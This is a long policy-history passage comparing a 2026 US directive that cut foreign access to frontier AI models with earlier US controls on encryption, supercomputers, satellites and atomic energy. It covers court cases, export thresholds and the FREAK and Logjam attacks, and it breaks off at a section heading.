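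European researchers disagreed about how to secure access to AI in the longer term. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chips and computing like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Such contracts would help only if they also bound the US government, since Anthropic cut off its customers because of a government order. But domestic models would take years, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen doubted that Europe had enough data centres or electricity.

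Companies mostly drew practical lessons. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, said in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that organisations should plan for losing a model as they do for losing a cloud provider. The head of Civo, a British cloud company, called the shutdown a wake-up call and urged the government to buy British, which would benefit his own business.

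By early December 2026, no allied government was known to have passed a law or started a spending programme because of the directive. Britain had announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware earlier in June, and the EU had already presented its own sovereignty package. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) appeared a month after the directive, but the expert group behind it had first met in April. In Britain, 20 members of Parliament supported an amendment that would require a digital sovereignty strategy within a year, but this is still only a proposal. The directive gave supporters of existing plans a vivid example, which may help them win later arguments over funding.

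### Reasons, hearings, appeals and time limits

The European and Korean measures gave companies more procedural protection than the June directive did, but they share one of its weaknesses.

| Measure | Reasons | Chance to be heard | Appeal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT order | Published | After the order took effect | Italian courts | None |
| South Korea's DeepSeek suspension | Announced publicly | Before the suspension | Unclear, since DeepSeek agreed to it | None |
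| EU market restriction under the AI Act | The developer must receive the exact grounds | Normally at least 10 working days, before the measure | EU courts | None |
| June directive | Not published by the government | Informal calls | Very limited | None |

In urgent cases, the AI Act lets the Commission act before hearing the developer, but the Commission must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure. Nobody has tested this procedure on a frontier model. The Commission spent more than three months on information requests after its powers began, while the June directive took effect at once. The EU was slower partly because of its safeguards and partly because the responsible office is still learning how to evaluate a model.

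None of the four measures has a fixed maximum length. The GDPR limits urgent measures to three months, but this limit did not apply to OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no European base. Italy partly made up for the lack of a limit by publishing its conditions for suspending the ban, so OpenAI knew what it had to do and outsiders could judge whether the demands were reasonable.

OpenAI could also have challenged the April 2023 conditions in court within 60 days, but ChatGPT was back in Italy in less than three weeks.

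## What did the export controls on encryption leave behind?

US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so for most of the 1990s American companies sold software with strong encryption at home and a deliberately weakened, breakable version abroad. These controls are the closest software parallel to the June directive, because in both cases the government tried to keep a general-purpose program from foreigners while letting Americans use it. Officials dropped most of the controls in 2000, but some are still in force, and many web servers still accepted the weakened encryption in 2015.

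### How encryption became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were governments and armies, and American intelligence agencies relied on reading other countries' messages. The State Department therefore put encryption on the Munitions List, the list of items that need an export licence under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the list's entries for tanks, body armour and software capable of keeping information secret.

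In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Businesses and private citizens could now use encryption without couriers to carry the keys, and the NSA began to worry about academic research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could break export law. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers gave advice.

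From 1992, officials quickly approved exports of mass-market encryption programs if the encryption was weak enough, with keys of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days. The same machine would need about 10²⁵ years to try every possible 128-bit key, the kind American customers could use. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations.

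### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer, gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that let anyone with a personal computer strongly encrypt email. It soon reached the internet and other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the government did not apply the export controls to printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

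In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, while two government agencies each held half of a second key unique to each chip. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and decrypt a call, using an extra field that the chip sent with it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this field with only a 16-bit code. A caller could generate random fields until the chip accepted a false one, which took about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but police could not decrypt it. Few people bought phones with the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to trust a device whose keys the US government held.

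### From munition to commercial product

In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. He explained in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (1996) that the Export Administration Act had lapsed in 1994. He therefore relied on emergency powers in the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). In a memorandum to his officials, Clinton wrote that encryption should return to the Munitions List if a new export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

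The transfer was part of a plan to spread "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a copy of each key for the police. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, saw this as another version of Clipper. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) objected that international communications would remain vulnerable because the main American manufacturers still had to follow the export rules.

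Key recovery never became standard. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules for banks, insurers and some other industries in 1998. On 14 January 2000, it let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. Industry saw the new rules as a victory, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000).

### Why the government gave up

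By 1999 foreign customers could easily buy strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. A George Washington University survey that year counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The controls also pushed American companies to develop encryption abroad. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that RSA Security hired foreign programmers because it was easier to import strong encryption than to export it. Foreigners could also get past Netscape's location checks and download the American version of its browser.

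American companies lobbied hard against the controls, and a majority of House members co-sponsored a bill to end most of them. Diffie and Susan Landau both worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and they describe seven years of effort that improved conditions for Sun's development and marketing. Their history is therefore partly an account by the winning side.

The lawsuits probably mattered too. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the controls, and the White House announced its new policy in September while that ruling still stood. But officials had been relaxing the rules since 1996, before any appeals court ruled against them. The public record doesn't show which pressure was decisive.

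The attacks of September 2001 gave the government a strong reason to reconsider its liberal encryption policy of 2000. Senator Judd Gregg called for guaranteed police access to encrypted messages, then dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau titled a 2002 article on the outcome *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. By then, banks and online shops depended on strong encryption, and restoring the controls would have harmed them. Path dependence thus protected the liberal policy, although the restrictions had come first and lasted much longer.

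### Is source code speech?

Three programmers asked the courts whether the government could require a licence to publish the human-readable source code of encryption programs, and each got a different answer.

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code. Officials told him that he could export the book but that a diskette with the same code was a munition. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. But he held that the government was restricting the code because of what it did, regardless of the ideas it expressed, so the restriction only had to be narrow and serve an important government interest. Karn objected that the control achieved nothing because foreigners could already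 get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey refused to second-guess the president's foreign-policy judgment.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later exempted the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him, and in 1997 extended her ruling to the new Commerce Department rules.

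In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled two to one against the licensing rules for encryption source code. The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations, because cryptographers use it to explain their methods precisely. It therefore held that requiring a licence before publication was a "prior restraint" on speech, which the Constitution rarely allows, and that the rules lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but that limit no longer applied once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

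Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein discuss ideas in source code, but thought most people who export it simply want to give someone a working tool. In his view, Bernstein could challenge the rules as they applied to his own work but could not overturn them for everyone.

A week after the decision, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called the ruling's survival "a huge 'if'". On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), but they never decided the case. After the Commerce Department changed the rules in January 2000, the case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003.

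Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that officials must show that the harm is real. They left the trial court to apply these principles to the new export rules.

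The encryption cases left little legal precedent. The Sixth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in only four states, and it doesn't settle whether any export control on encryption was unconstitutional. The government avoided a final answer by changing its rules while the cases were still open. The withdrawal of the June directive may likewise prevent a final answer in Legion LegalTech's lawsuit.

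### Would the reasoning protect an AI model?

Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code because people can read it. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so they are closer to object code, which only a machine uses. The Bernstein panel expressly gave no opinion on object code. A researcher could argue that scientists exchange weights to study them. The government would reply, as Nelson did about encryption, that nearly everyone wants them for what they do.

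Even if a court found that weights are speech, the government could still restrict their export. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A narrow control on weights could survive the same analysis if the government had evidence of a specific danger.

Customers of a hosted model such as Fable 5 receive no code, so their case would depend on whether the model's answers are speech, and whose. If a court found they were the developer's speech, some of the reasoning in Bernstein would become useful. The panel held that cutting off only a foreign audience still restricts an American speaker. It also objected to broad discretion, open-ended delay and the lack of judicial review, and the June directive had all three. But because the opinion was withdrawn, a judge could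 adopt its reasoning but would not have to.

### What is still in the export rules

The Commerce Department never stopped regulating encryption. Its control list still covers products with secret keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits. Those thresholds separated weak products from strong ones in the 1990s, but practically every phone and web browser now exceeds them. Exporters rely on Licence Exception ENC, a standing permission that lets them sell most encryption products to most countries without applying for individual licences.

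The exception requires paperwork. A company can classify many products itself and report them to BIS once a year. For more sensitive products, such as some network equipment, it must submit technical details and may have to wait 30 days before exporting. It may also have to report sales twice a year. In 2021 BIS stopped requiring email notice of published source code that uses standard encryption. The ban has thus become a reporting system, which companies with compliance staff can manage and have little reason to oppose.

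A definition from 1996 also still applies, under which "export" includes putting a program online where foreigners can download it, unless the publisher takes precautions. It covers only encryption software. This weakens Lutnick's reading of the law, because officials who wanted to control online distribution wrote an explicit rule for it. Even that rule covers only the transfer of software, so it would not apply to a customer who uses a program on someone else's server.

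### How old weak encryption endangered new users

The controls also changed how secure websites work. When a browser connects to a secure website, it first agrees with the server on an encryption method. Netscape designed this negotiation in the 1990s, when American servers had to handle both domestic browsers with strong encryption and export versions with weak encryption, so it included weak "export" methods. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

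In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Many websites protect the start of a connection with RSA, which depends on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can unlock the connection. FREAK worked as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for normal RSA.
2. An attacker between them changes this into a request for export RSA.
3. The server sends back a 512-bit key.
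4. The browser should reject a weak key that it never asked for, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker finds the primes and can then read and alter everything sent over the connection.

The researchers found the primes for such keys in about seven and a half hours each, on computers rented for $104. Many servers kept the same export key until they were restarted, so an attacker who broke it could use it against every vulnerable visitor whose connection they could intercept. The bug affected Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome. Those affected included Americans with modern browsers, whom the export rules had never required to use weak encryption.

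Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) is the journal version of their study. Logjam affected the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. In this method, the server picks a large prime *p*, a base *g* and a secret number *b*, then sends the remainder when *gᵇ* is divided by *p*. An attacker who works out *b* can calculate the shared key. Most of that work depends only on *p*, and 92% of the affected popular sites used one of two 512-bit primes. After spending a week on each prime, the team could find *b* in about 70 seconds.

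Logjam worked even when the browser wasn't faulty, because the server's signed message did not name the encryption method the server had chosen. The browser therefore couldn't tell that the weak prime came from the export version.

| Attack | Servers measured in March 2015 | Share accepting the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | All with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7%, later 6.5% |
| FREAK | The million most popular domains | 9.6%, later 8.5% |
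| Logjam | The million most popular domains | 8.4% |

The FREAK figures come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). Most of the vulnerable servers seem to have belonged to companies that deliver web pages for many other sites, which explains why the first figure fell so fast. Green notes that the affected sites included those of the NSA and the White House, and the FBI's page for tips from the public.

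One of the researchers argued in conference slides, *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules earlier. That is probably right, since Netscape would have had no reason to build in the weak methods. But programmers also made the mistakes that let attackers exploit those methods, and server operators had fifteen years to switch them off. The researchers demonstrated both attacks, but there is little public evidence that criminals used them.

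### The control on intrusion software

A similar dispute over tools for breaking into computers began in December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its common list. Members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences and then extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The control applied to systems for creating, delivering or operating such software, and to the technology for developing it.

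The European Union added the control to its own law at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version and asked for comments. Security researchers objected that they use the same methods as attackers when they find and fix flaws. A researcher might have needed a licence to send a foreign company the details of a flaw in its product, or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

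BIS received more than 260 comments and dropped its draft that summer. The United States then went back to Wassenaar, and in December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. BIS published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the first international text. The rule included a new licence exception for most legitimate security work and took effect in March 2022.

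This history shows that the first text of a rule does not always last. Drafters copied the definition from Wassenaar into European law, so it was a template precedent, but a public comment period gave American researchers a chance to change it before it applied to them. The June directive had no comment period, so security experts could object only after Fable 5 had gone offline.

### Where AI resembles encryption, and where it differs

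Foreign competitors made the controls on both encryption and AI less useful. Chinese developers already publish the weights of capable models, much as foreign companies sold strong encryption in the 1990s. The parallel is weaker at the frontier if Mythos 5 leads its rivals, as Anthropic claims. A few months' lead over foreign models may be worth protecting, but the case for a control weakens as those models catch up.

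Official discretion can also discourage companies from complaining. The National Academies reported in 1996 that software vendors felt "at the mercy of" export regulators and so had reason to hide their complaints. Anthropic publicly disputed the June directive but left a customer to sue over it. Other developers depend on the same officials for a smooth release, so their silence is weak evidence that they approve.

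Central hosting is the most important difference. Prosecutors couldn't recall PGP once it was online, but Anthropic shut down Fable 5 everywhere in one evening because the weights were on servers it controlled or could disconnect. Hosting therefore removes one of the main reasons the encryption controls failed, and a control on a hosted model can work, at least for a while. Such a control should also leave less behind in other people's software, because a developer can delete an access rule from its own systems when the order ends. But published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was.

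Frontier models are also much more expensive to develop than encryption software was. One programmer could write PGP at home, whereas the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Officials who want to restrict frontier models have only a few companies to deal with, and those companies can't move their data centres abroad as easily as RSA Security could move its programming. But small developers can often reproduce last year's capabilities cheaply, so the high cost makes only the newest models easier to restrict.

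The evidence of harm is also stronger for AI in some respects. In the 1990s the government mostly argued that it would lose intelligence, a claim outsiders couldn't check, while online shoppers could see the benefits of encryption. In July 2026 companies disclosed break-ins by AI agents, which make restrictions easier to defend politically than lost wiretaps did. The break-ins don't justify the June directive in hindsight, because blocking foreign customers would not have prevented them.

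## What happened when controls on computers and satellites were fixed in law?

The Commerce Department dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000 without a vote in Congress. By then, Congress had made it harder for the executive branch to loosen controls on two other technologies. In November 1997 it wrote a performance limit for exported computers into the annual defence act, and in October 1998 it ordered all commercial satellites onto the Munitions List. The president could still raise the computer limit after a waiting period, and did so repeatedly. But he could not take satellites off the list, and they stayed there for more than fifteen years.

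### How the government measured a computer

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarine sensors, so officials wanted a number that would distinguish these computers from office machines. They chose "composite theoretical performance", an estimate based mainly on the speed of a machine's processors and measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

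A computer above the limit needed an export licence. From January 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers the buyer's country was in. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the limits in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The first two limits in this table predate the tiers.

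| Announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That means it doubled about every ten months.

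### What Congress added in 1997

After the government relaxed the rules in 1996, exporters shipped computers to China and Russia without licences. GAO (1998) reported that 17 of them went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to tell the other agencies involved, and if any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

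The president could raise the 2,000 limit only by sending Congress a report on whether other countries sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new limit took effect 180 days after the report. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

The White House had warned that the ten-day notice could cause a "bureaucratic logjam". But the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that a Commerce Department official, testifying to Congress, estimated affected exports at only about two computers a week. The number soon grew, and between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers and processor upgrades for tier 3 countries, or about 44 a week. Officials did use the notices to catch some doubtful sales, demanding a licence application in more than 10% of cases, according to a GAO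 finding cited at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

In July 1999, the administration raised the civilian licence limit from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS immediately, because it had set that limit itself. The notification limit was in the statute, so the increase from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS could not take effect for about 180 days (Federal Register, 1999).

### How soon an ordinary computer passed the limit

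In 1998 the limit of 2,000 MTOPS still made sense. Tier 3 countries could not freely buy faster machines from foreign suppliers, according to testimony in GAO's *Export Controls*. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists single chips on sale in October 1999 that were already above it:

- **Limit set in November 1997:** 2,000 MTOPS
- **AMD Athlon, 700 MHz:** 2,130 MTOPS
- **Motorola G4, 400 MHz:** 2,469 MTOPS, or 23% over the limit

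A Motorola chip passed the 1997 export limit of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) after 23 months. Apple put the chip in a desktop computer and ran a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks. By 2004, most new desktops reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 1997 limit.

### Did the limits follow security or the market?

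Officials mostly set each new limit just above the performance of a computer they expected to go on sale. A computer with four of Intel's coming Pentium chips would reach 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight would reach 12,251, so officials set the July 1999 limits at 6,500 and 12,300. In August 2000 they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS and set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 corresponded to a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

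In his 1999 report, the president argued that computers at every level had significant military uses, so no limit could separate safe machines from dangerous ones. The administration therefore asked which computers were too common to control. That was reasonable, but the law also required an assessment of the effect on national security, and GAO found none in the report. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report was also incomplete, covering only 22 of 172 known military uses below the new limit.

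Defence officials told GAO that the market, and what the administration believed it could control, had determined the new limit in 2002. An industry coalition had asked for the increase, and the administration named ten companies that it expected to sell the 32-chip server soon. By May 2002 only one of them, Unisys, was making it. The new limit also lifted controls on computers powerful enough for 98% of the Defense Department's own military work. The adjustable limit could therefore also be too loose, because officials relied on companies' forecasts and relaxed it too early.

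The State Department replied that the limit no longer mattered much, because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. GAO had made a similar point two years earlier, when clusters of easily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS and the limit was 28,000. But running a cluster was harder than building one, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. A strict limit would probably have slowed a foreign weapons laboratory without stopping it.

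### Changing the measure took longer

Officials could raise the MTOPS threshold quickly, but they kept using MTOPS long after experts had lost confidence in it. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already called it a poor benchmark. President Clinton recommended repealing the statutory requirements in January 2001. The Commerce Secretary later told GAO that only a change in the statute could replace or eliminate MTOPS, but the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207 in May 2003.

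In 2006 the administration replaced it anyway. President Bush sent Congress a report in February, and the new measure, "adjusted peak performance", took effect in April through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit military research, and 0.3 for the rest. The limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a non-vector machine reaches at 2.5 trillion calculations a second:

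2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75

Congress last amended the provision in October 2000, and the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title still prints it with the old measure. Officials had instead used a procedure for raising the number to change what the number measured. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the report to Congress for again failing to meet the law's requirements.

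The reporting duty outlasted the measure it was written for. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. Another report went to Congress in June 2016, nearly nineteen years after the act.

### Satellites and the inquiry into China

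In the 1990s American companies often launched commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed just after launch and killed people in a nearby village. Engineers from Loral and its rival Hughes helped review the accident, and their findings reached the Chinese without a State Department licence. Critics feared the findings could also improve China's missiles. That year President Clinton moved communications satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls.

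In 1998 the House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate the two companies, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that its mandate soon covered computers too. Before the committee reported its findings, Congress put all commercial satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List through the defence act for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed in October 1998. The change took effect on 15 March 1999, two months before the committee's public report came out.

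The government could already punish what the companies had done. Loral settled civil charges for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. The new statute was meant to keep technology from China, but it reached much further, because it treated even a television satellite for a Canadian broadcaster as a munition. A foreign manufacturer that used one listed American part needed the State Department's permission to export the whole satellite. European suppliers gained business as a result. The company now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets began launching them in 2005.

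### How much business did the controls cost?

American satellite manufacturers lost a large part of the market after 1999, but estimates of the loss differ widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the law changed, said in 2012 that the manufacturers' share of the world market had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that it had fallen from 83% in 1999 to 50%. The association's figures start four years before the controls took effect, so the controls can't explain all of the decline they show.

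Estimates of the financial losses are just as hard to reconcile. The trade group put lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, space companies blamed the controls for about $2.4 billion in lost sales over four years, or $600 million a year. Even the lower figure relies on companies' guesses about why customers went elsewhere.

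The telecommunications crash of 2001 also hurt American manufacturers by cutting demand for satellites, and European companies merged and became stronger rivals. Customers order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can shift market shares considerably. The controls probably made the decline worse, since some foreign buyers asked for satellites without American parts, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of the other causes.

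### Fourteen years to change the statute

In June 2009 the House voted to let the president take satellites off the Munitions List, but the Senate didn't act on the bill. Congress had to be persuaded that a change was safe, and in April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites and their parts could move to the Commerce Department's list without harming national security. The defence act for fiscal 2013, signed in January 2013, gave the president that authority. The State and Commerce Departments, which are responsible for export licences, published new rules in May 2014, and most of them took effect that November.

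The 2013 act still bars exports of these satellites and parts to China, including for launch there, a restriction Congress kept from its 1998 policy. The agencies cannot relax that restriction on their own, but they can adjust the rest. In January 2017, 26 months after the new rules took effect, they raised the limit on telescope size for imaging satellites from 35 to 50 centimetres without another act of Congress.

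### Which mistakes were easiest to correct?

| What needed changing | Who could change it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Licence limit for computers | The administration | It could act at once |
| Notification limit for computers | The president, after a report to Congress | 180 days, later 60 |
| MTOPS as a measure | Congress, in the Commerce Department's view; the administration did it | More than 10 years from the 1995 study |
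| Satellites on the Munitions List | Congress, then the agencies | Almost 16 years |

A direct comparison of the two industries is unreliable because computer makers were larger, their products improved faster, and satellites were at the centre of a scandal about China. The computer limits of July 1999 are better evidence. The same officials raised two limits for the same reason, and only the increase to the statutory one was delayed. The delay was short because Congress had specified how the president could change that limit, a power the satellite law did not give him.

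Flexibility also had a drawback, because the administration repeatedly raised the computer limit without the security assessment that the law required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the same fault in the January 2001 increase. The duty to report gave GAO something to check, and the public can still read its findings, but it did not prevent the increases from going ahead without the required assessment.

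### What this means for a compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold for AI, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, could go out of date as the 2,000 MTOPS limit did. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $6 million in ten years. Universities and medium-sized companies might then have to meet duties that legislators designed for a few of the richest developers. BIS can revise the limit in its November 2026 chip rule by regulation, but California's legislature would have to amend the statute to change its threshold.

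The computer controls are less reassuring about the opposite problem, a threshold too high to catch dangerous models, because every revision in the table raised the limit. Manufacturers had a strong reason to ask for each increase, but a developer just below an AI threshold has no reason to ask for a lower one. Officials would have to notice the problem themselves and lower the threshold against industry's wishes.

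Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not decide from compute alone what a developer must do. The 1997 notification duty worked much like this. An exporter could ship a computer above 2,000 MTOPS if no agency objected within ten days. When ordinary desktops passed the limit, the outdated limit caused paperwork and delay but did not block exports.

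This reply is convincing as long as crossing the threshold triggers only a light requirement, such as a report or a test. It is weaker if legislators later attach licences or emergency orders to the same threshold. A threshold used as a filter also misses models below it unless officials can examine those too, as they can under the EU's AI Act.

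## How long did the first rules for atomic energy and genetic engineering last?

Unlike the American limits on computers and satellites, which applied to products that companies were already selling, the first rules for atomic energy and genetic engineering came before either had much of an industry. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on atomic energy and made most knowledge about it secret. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies eight years later, but the secrecy rule is still in force after eighty years. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some of their experiments. The biologists ended this moratorium after seven months, but American universities still have the safety committees that followed it.

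### A government monopoly on atomic energy

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The Act moved the nuclear programme from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies could work for the AEC under contract, but they could not own a nuclear power station.

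The U.S. Congress wrote in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that it expected to revise the law.

Even so, the Act's secrecy rule was very broad. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Restricted data is secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until the government releases it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides they should be. The definition doesn't depend on who had the idea, so in principle a professor working alone with library books could create a secret that she was not allowed to publish.

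According to a history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. Presidents have mostly relied on executive orders to protect other military secrets.

The Act also stopped the AEC from sharing this information with other countries, including Britain. British scientists had helped to build the first bombs, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that their countries would continue working together after the war. But the agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew about it when they voted. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, after spending more time and money than it would have needed with American information.

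### What Congress opened in 1954 and 1958

Congress made a small exception in *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the AEC give other nations certain restricted data if the president approved and a congressional committee was told. The AEC still could not share weapon designs.

The larger change came in August 1954, when the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) replaced the government's monopoly on reactors with a licensing system that included construction permits, hearings and judicial review. By then Britain was building a nuclear power station, the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device, and American companies wanted to build reactors of their own. The government still owned the fuel until 1964. Companies needed to read secret reactor research before they could design a plant, so the AEC began giving them access permits.

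Licensing created an industry with a strong interest in keeping parts of the system. In 1957 Congress set a temporary ten-year cap on what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. It has extended the cap repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and the cap now runs until the end of 2065. The cap has outlasted the AEC, which Congress split up in a 1974 law after critics objected that the same body promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licences.

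The ban on sharing weapon designs with Britain lasted twelve years. The 1954 Act still prohibited exchanges of restricted data, except under its section 144, until there were "effective and enforceable international safeguards", according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration became keener to pool research with its allies. Congress amended section 144 in July 1958 so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in building its own weapons. Only Britain met this condition, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States the day after the amendment.

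Britain therefore regained access by developing the weapon independently, which suggested to other governments that they could overcome an American restriction the same way. Britain's exception has lasted much longer than the ban. The two governments used to have to renew part of the agreement roughly every ten years, but they removed the last expiry date in 2024.

### United States v. Progressive

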